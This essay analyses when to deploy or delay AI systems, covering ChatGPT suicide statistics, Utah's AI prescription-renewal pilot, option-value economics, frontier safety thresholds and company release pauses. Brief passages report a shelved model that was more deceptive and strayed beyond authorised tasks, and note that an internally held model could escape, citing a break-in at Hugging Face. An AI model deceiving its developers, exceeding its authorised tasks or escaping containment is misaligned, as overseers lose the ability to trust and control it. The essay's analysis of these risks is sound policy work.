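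The count is uncertain because OpenAI's detection system can't find most of the real cases without also raising some false alarms. If 0.1% of users, or 800,000 people, were planning suicide and the system detected 80% of them, it would find 640,000 and miss 160,000. If it also wrongly flagged just 7 in every 10,000 other users, that would add about 560,000 people and bring the total to 1.2 million, nearly half of them false alarms.

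Even a perfect count of users who tell ChatGPT about suicide plans would not show that it makes people suicidal. In an American government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT's users were similar, and each user with a plan mentioned it to the chatbot in five or six different weeks of the year, about 0.15% of users would do so in an average week, even if the chatbot had caused none of the plans.

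The figure also doesn't measure what happened after the conversation. OpenAI would report the same 0.15% whether ChatGPT prevented more suicides than it caused or the reverse. Suppose 1,000 of the 1.2 million people would have died by suicide in the following months if they had never used a chatbot. If ChatGPT prevented 200 of those suicides and caused 50 others, 850 people would die. If it prevented 50 and caused 200, 1,150 would die.

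On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI's October 2025 model gave acceptable answers 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate can't be applied to the 1.2 million to estimate how many people a week got a bad answer, because OpenAI chose the test conversations for being likely to go wrong. An unacceptable answer also doesn't necessarily lead to a death. OpenAI's estimate that unacceptable replies fell by 65% in real conversations is more useful, though the company defined "unacceptable" and did the counting.

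To measure how many deaths a chatbot causes or prevents, researchers would have to compare similar people whom it treated differently. OpenAI could ask users to join a trial while they were well. If one of them later seemed suicidal, the chatbot would choose at random between two responses, such as continuing a supportive conversation or moving quickly to a crisis line. Clinicians would have to disagree about which response was better, and they may, since those who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

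Suppose 200 in every 100,000 of these users would die within a year. Detecting a reduction of one fifth would take about 176,000 people in each group. If 5% would attempt suicide, detecting the same relative reduction in attempts would take about 6,700 in each group. Attempts are a surrogate for deaths, as tumour shrinkage is in the accelerated approval of cancer drugs, but they measure harm to users much more directly than a score for the chatbot's replies does. Such a trial would show which version of the chatbot was safer. Testing whether either version was better than no chatbot would require a trial like Therabot's, but much larger and with people who had no other help.

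### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah announced that it would let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and only for patients who already take them. The system checks for warning signs and drug interactions. It sends the renewal to a pharmacy if it finds none, and refers the patient to a clinician in uncertain cases. Medical Economics (2026) reported that each renewal cost the patient $4.

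Doctors check the early cases before the system acts alone, though accounts of the details differ. Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes doctors reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Medical Economics describes them reviewing the first 250 decisions in each class of drug. The difference matters because 250 patients spread across 192 drugs would average little more than one case per drug.

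If doctors found no dangerous decision among 250, the rule of three would put the rate below about 1 in 83. Another 1,000 clean cases would lower that limit to 1 in 417, which could still mean 240 dangerous renewals in every 100,000. That may be acceptable if a typical mistake is renewing a blood-pressure tablet for a month too long, since patients whose tablets run out are in danger too, but it would be far too many if the mistakes killed people. So besides setting the number of cases to review, the state has to decide what kinds of error, and how many, would require doctors to keep reviewing renewals.

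Utah also had to choose a baseline when it considered whether to require Doctronic to see each patient's existing health record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) assessed the advantages of this requirement against the often incomplete information that American prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a prescription.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July doctors were still reviewing every prescription renewal, and that Doctronic expected to automate the process fully soon. The pilot's five-member supervisory board consisted of AI specialists and had no doctors, which is a poor fit for a board that has to recognise bad prescriptions. But HLTH (2026) explains that Doctronic must send the state monthly reports, and that its system can prescribe only because Utah has temporarily waived some of its laws. The state can end the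 pilot by letting the waiver lapse.

| | Penda's AI Consult | Utah's pilot | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it may do | Warn a clinician | Renew existing prescriptions for 192 drugs | Answer almost any question |
| Who checks it | The clinician, at every visit | A doctor at first, then samples | Usually only the user |
| Test before wider use | An audit of 100 cases for harmful advice | At least 250 cases reviewed by doctors | OpenAI's own tests |
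| Who can stop it | Penda | Doctronic or the state | OpenAI, or a court after a lawsuit |

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional dependence and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, but it did not name a score that would block a release. ChatGPT needed no permit, so regulators have little to suspend. Italy's data protection authority did force OpenAI to withdraw it there for about four weeks in 2023, but for privacy reasons.

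A general chatbot can't have boundaries as tight as Utah's. People will tell it that they want to die whatever its maker intended, and refusing to discuss the subject could harm them too. Withholding it until a trial was complete would also deprive people who have nobody else to ask. The case for a bounded pilot is much stronger for a separate health product, because people can keep using whatever they used before. OpenAI did begin with a bounded pilot for ChatGPT Health. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that OpenAI first offered the service to a small group of early users outside the European Union, Switzerland and Britain. The service had already reached millions of people when Ramaswamy and colleagues published their test, within about two months of the launch. Keeping the group small until outsiders had checked the service's advice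 on emergencies would have delayed OpenAI by a few weeks.

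## When harm cannot be undone: the case for waiting

OpenAI can correct ChatGPT Health's advice on emergencies whenever it finds a fault, but the correction comes too late for anyone who has already followed the advice. Other decisions are harder to correct, such as releasing a model for anyone to download. Economists showed in the 1970s that waiting has a value of its own in such cases, as long as someone will learn something in the meantime.

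### A choice between now and next year

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the choice between preserving land and developing it. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment Decisions under Uncertainty*. Their reasoning also applies to deploying an immature system.

Suppose a company can deploy a system now or a year from now. Deployment brings benefits worth 10 this year and 40 in later years. There is a 20% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case it also causes a loss of 200 that nobody can prevent once the system is in use.

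| The company's choice | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 10 + 40 − 0.2 × 200 | 10 |
| Wait for tests that reveal the truth | 0.8 × 40 | 32 |
| Wait, when only use can reveal the truth | 40 − 0.2 × 200 | 0 |
| Deploy now, with a recall after a loss of 20 | 10 + 0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 20 | 38 |

If the tests are good, a company that waits gives up this year's 10 but never deploys a dangerous system, so waiting is worth three times as much as deploying now. If only use can reveal the danger, the company gives up the 10 and knows no more next year than it does today. If the company can recall the system, it does better to deploy at once and stop if the system turns out to be dangerous than to wait for the tests.

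The option value is the amount that learning adds to the value of waiting, here 32 − 0 = 32. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that it is the same quantity as the value of postponing an investment in a factory, and that it is zero if the investor learns nothing by postponing. Arrow and Fisher treated it as a kind of tax. A company that ignores the possibility of learning compares 10 for deploying with 0 for waiting, and deploys. A tax of 32 on deploying early would lower the 10 to −22, and the company would correctly wait.

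A positive option value doesn't always mean that waiting is best. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains that people easily confuse the two. If this year's benefit were 40 instead of 10, deploying now would be worth 40, and the company should deploy now even though the option value would still be 32.

The possibility of learning also lowers the risk that a company should accept. In this example, deploying now is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 1 in 4 with no tests, but that threshold falls to 1 in 16 if perfect tests are a year away. Even imperfect tests can justify waiting. If they detect a dangerous system only a third of the time and never flag a safe one, waiting is worth 10.7, still slightly more than deploying now.

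### Two models of how fast to adopt AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to a whole economy. Each industry can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause harm that appears only later, and some industries will then be unable to switch back.

In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that such a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives after 20 years on average and traps half of the industries using the technology. An industry that adopts at the start therefore has about a 1 in 200 chance of getting trapped in the first year. If years pass without a disaster, the estimated chance that one is coming falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The industries that could do the least damage should adopt first, and those that could do the most should adopt last. If the new technology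 improves by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption of a technology that improves by 3.8% a year should take almost 60 years. The wait is this long, despite the benefits of a better technology, because they assume that the damage grows along with the technology's abilities. They discount the future at 4% a year, so a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year is equivalent to losing about 71 today if it grows by 2.6% a year, and 500 if it grows by 3.8%.

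The 40 and 60 years depend heavily on these inputs. The new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so adopting it early brings little benefit. By the model's formula, even the least dangerous industries should wait about 18 years in the slower case. The general result, that adoption should start slowly and speed up when some damage is permanent and only time reveals it, is more believable than the dates. Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly, because other people bear part of the damage. They suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

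Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes one assumption, so that people discover harm only by using the technology. The chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so full adoption always reveals whether it is harmful.

Suppose full use of a technology brings benefits worth 10 a year, but there is a 30% chance that it also does 40 a year of harm. A regulator who could never learn more would reject it, because it loses 2 a year on average. If adoption is reversible, the regulator should still try it for a year. There is a 70% chance that the technology proves harmless and brings 10 in the second year, so the two years together are worth −2 + 7, or 5, on average.

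If adoption is irreversible, the best choice depends on how likely the regulator initially thinks harm is. At a 20% chance of harm, a regulator who could learn nothing would adopt the technology everywhere at once, but one who can learn from its use should start with two-thirds of the economy and wait for evidence before extending it to the rest. At 26%, a regulator who could learn nothing would never adopt it, but one who can learn should start with just under half of the economy. Above about 29%, with these numbers, the expected harm from a trial outweighs the value of what the regulator would learn.

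Acemoglu and Lensman's model and Gans's model differ in how society learns about a technology's danger. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that it learns at the same rate however many industries use the technology. They think this is reasonable because people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread, but they leave the alternative for later work. Gans assumes that society learns only through use. If laboratories can find the harm instead, the case for faster adoption in Gans's model disappears.

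### How much use the learning takes

Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction in 1985, using oil as an example. A company has to drill to find out whether there is oil off the Californian coast, but biologists can study what a spill would do to the wildlife without any drilling. Fisher and Hanemann thought most disputes about irreversible development were like the second case, since the main uncertainty was usually about environmental damage. They also pointed out that even when learning does require development, a small amount of development may be enough.

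Suppose the danger in the earlier example shows up only in use, but a pilot with 5% of users will reveal it and can do only 5% of the damage. Running the pilot and then deciding is worth 30.9, almost as much as waiting for perfect tests. This calculation fails if a single user can cause the whole loss, for example by making a weapon, because a small release then risks nearly as much as a large one.

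Some harms also take time to appear, however many people use a system. If a drug damages the liver after ten years, giving it to a million people instead of a thousand will not reveal the damage next month. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning from both use and the passage of time, for a company that can expand its technology but never shrink it. The company may know more than the regulator, and it may ignore some of the harm to other people or receive too much of the gain.

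In the model, the regulator should limit how far the technology may spread by each date and revise the limit as evidence arrives. The limit holds back a company that is merely impatient, but a company that privately learns of a danger can still go more slowly, which helps everyone. No other policy in the model, including taxes, guarantees a better result in the worst case, and the regulator has no reason to abandon this one halfway through.

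Koh and Sanguanmoo's theory supports a gradual release but doesn't specify a pace. To set the limit, the regulator has to work out how fast it would expand the technology if the choice were its own, using only what it knows. That requires the same estimates of benefit, danger and learning that companies and their critics dispute.

### When every copy fails at once

In the first example, deploying early was the best choice because a recall stopped the loss at 20. With the same numbers, deploying now beats waiting for tests only if the recall keeps the loss below 50. A correlated failure can push the loss past 50 before anyone reacts.

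If each car in a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stalling on any given day, and the cars stall independently, there will be about 110 stalls a year, spread over the city and easy to clear. If instead a shared fault stalls all 3,000 cars together on one day in 10,000, and none stall on other days, the average number of stalls is the same. But the stalled cars will block the city, and ambulances may not get through.

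Over three years, a regulator would see about 330 stalls in the first fleet and could estimate the risk well, but would have a 90% chance of seeing none in the second. If there were none, the regulator could conclude from the rule of three only that the whole second fleet fails less than once a year, however many millions of miles the cars had driven. Each mile is a separate test for an ordinary fault, but a fault that strikes all the cars at once is tested only when something happens that could trigger it.

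In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left many Waymo cars stopped in the street. Waymo had driven about 171 million miles by then, which gave good evidence about everyday crashes. But those miles can have included very few large power cuts, so they were poor evidence about how the fleet would behave in one.

Koopman and Widen explain that this also undermines forecasts of deaths based on the number of minor crashes, because those forecasts assume that failures happen independently. A faulty update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company had time to reverse it, with no earlier rise in minor crashes as a warning. Because all the cars share one computer driver, a larger fleet increases both the benefit of a lesson learned by one car and the harm from a shared fault.

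An operator can reduce the risk by updating a few cars at a time, or by keeping enough remote staff to handle a day when many cars need help at once. Most of the harm from a stalled fleet is reversible, since someone can tow the cars away. But much of the harm can't be undone when a language model helps thousands of people attack computer networks in the same week, or when copies of a dangerous model are already on other people's machines.

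### What would stop a release

Most leading AI developers have published policies describing which abilities would make a model too dangerous to release without further protection. The policies are hard to compare because some describe what the model can do and others describe the harm that would follow. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) sets out the wording for cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold is reached when a model's help leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anthropic's policy of February 2026 had no threshold for cyberattacks.

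These differences mattered that April, when two new models became the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did it in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI treated the model as High and added safeguards. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did it in 6 of 10, but no rule in Anthropic's policy required a response. Anthropic still restricted the model to selected organisations, as Epoch AI describes in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), but outsiders could not have predicted that caution from its policy.

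Even a written threshold may do little to settle whether to deploy a system. The test in Anthropic's policy is whether a model would "significantly help" people make chemical or biological weapons. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged in April 2026 that, read literally, many existing models already met the stricter of its two thresholds, and said it would probably change the wording.

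*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies often used words such as "severe" instead of setting a measurable limit. Several also measured risk relative to competitors, so the baseline can shift as competitors' risk changes.

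In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI set two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological weapons, and be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure.

Anyone with the same test can check such a number, which is an advantage over a word like "severe". But neither number follows from an estimate of harm. If a model answered 1 in 20 restricted queries at random, someone who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. A limit of one half on dishonesty is also very lenient, unless the test is far harder than ordinary use.

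### Setting the threshold by expected harm

Anterola and colleagues propose starting from the harm each kind of cyberattack causes, which they estimate by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. They do this with and without AI, add up the differences, and adjust the total for how widely the developer releases the model.

By one estimate, cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year. A calculation based on that estimate found that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview, through the developer's servers, would raise the cost by $67.9 billion. To keep the increase below $1 billion, a figure taken from California's definition of a catastrophic risk, a developer would have to cut harmful use to about 1.5% of what public access would allow.

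As of June 2026, only use inside the company was clearly acceptable for the most advanced models. Access for vetted customers might also be acceptable, but only if independent audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked. Public access was far above the acceptable limit, even with ordinary safeguards.

The researchers offer the figures as illustrative guesses and don't intend the result as a rule for releases. About three-quarters of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where AI also helps defenders. Even if defenders offset all of that harm, $18.3 billion would remain. If cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the bottom of the estimated range, the remainder would be about $3.7 billion. The conclusion about public access therefore holds up fairly well under both doubts, but it still depends on guesses about how much AI helps attackers.

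The limit is harder to defend. California's $1 billion refers to damage from one incident, whereas the $67.9 billion is a yearly total, mostly from small crimes. The method also leaves out the benefits of release. A fixed limit on harm would have banned the car, and weighing harm against what is lost by waiting might justify a higher limit for a model that does a great deal of good.

The finding about internal use covers only misuse by people. Keeping a model inside the company doesn't contain it if it can get out, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

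Better methods for estimating AI risks may take years to develop. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts and concludes that nobody agrees on which method is best, even though European rules call for "state of the art" methods. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail and estimate the chance of each, but nobody can yet make such a list for a model that people use for almost everything.

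### Two companies that waited

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), cited reports that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, according to thezvi's *AI #195* (2026).

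This is close to the case where tests reveal the danger. OpenAI found the fault without exposing the public to it, and users waited only a month or two for a stronger model. Unless GPT-6.1 Astra would have done something extraordinary in those weeks, users lost little by waiting.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

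The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Each week of delay would therefore postpone them by half a day at most. Anthropic continues smaller-scale research during the delay.

By that estimate, the delay does little to help the rest of the world prepare. It may still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses the six weeks to fix something it could not fix as well after training began. The pause on general releases has a clearer purpose, because it ends when the filters improve rather than on a set date. That pause would be easier to judge if Anthropic had said how good the filters must be.

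### The people who die while we wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delay can also be deadly. He thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure most diseases and even ageing. He compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The usual comparison, with Russian roulette, leaves out the deaths that would happen without it.

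In the simplest version of the argument, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Developing it would then raise their life expectancy unless it had more than a 97% chance of killing them all, since 3% of 1,400 is about 40.

The choice between superintelligence now and later is less dramatic than the choice between now and never, because a delay can make the technology safer. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. On a rough calculation, another year's delay is worth those deaths if it lowers the chance of killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If the chance is 10% and a year of safety research removes a fifth of it, the risk falls by 2 points and waiting is right. Once the chance has fallen to 3%, the same research removes only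 0.6 points, and going ahead is better. Under many of Bostrom's assumptions, the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when there is a real system to study.

Bostrom is right that both deploying and waiting can cause irreversible harm. Some people will die of cancer during a pause, and a calculation that includes only deaths caused by the machine will always favour waiting. But his conclusion depends on a benefit that nobody has shown to be possible, and he counts only people already alive. Anyone who cares about later generations has a much stronger reason to avoid extinction, because it would prevent those generations from ever existing, while a delay of a few years would do them little harm.

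The 97% figure is also similar to the gamble in D'Alembert's deadly lottery, which he doubted anyone would enter even though its average outcome was good. In this case, a few companies would be entering everyone into the lottery.

The argument that waiting lets people die has little force against Anthropic's six-week delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so if the delay postpones powerful AI by only two or three days, at most about half a million deaths are at stake, not the seven million that occur in six weeks. The half-million figure also assumes the AI would have prevented every death. A postponement that short would also give safety work little extra time.

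### When only one developer waits

If one developer holds back a model, its rivals may still release theirs. Companies recognise this limit on acting alone. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic describing safety as "a collective action problem" and Google DeepMind making a similar point about its own policy.

How much one company's restraint achieves depends on the danger. Suppose four developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster through a laboratory accident. The chance of at least one disaster is 18.5%. If one developer stops and the others continue, it falls to 14.3%, a large reduction for a single company. Withholding one of four similar models does little to prevent misuse, however, because an attacker needs only one suitable model. Withholding the best model can still give defenders time to repair their software before other developers catch up.

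When a developer pauses, its rivals may speed up, and it may lose customers to a less careful company. These are good reasons for a rule that binds all developers, but weaker reasons to release a model that has failed the developer's own tests, because the release would add a known danger to whatever rivals do.

Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum standard that outsiders could check. One version would require stronger safeguards once tests reliably show that a model can sometimes complete the 32-step attack, with the number of attempts and the computing budget fixed in advance. Both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would have triggered this requirement in April. No authority can yet enforce such a standard across companies. California can fine developers for breaking their own safety policies, but not for falling short of a common standard.
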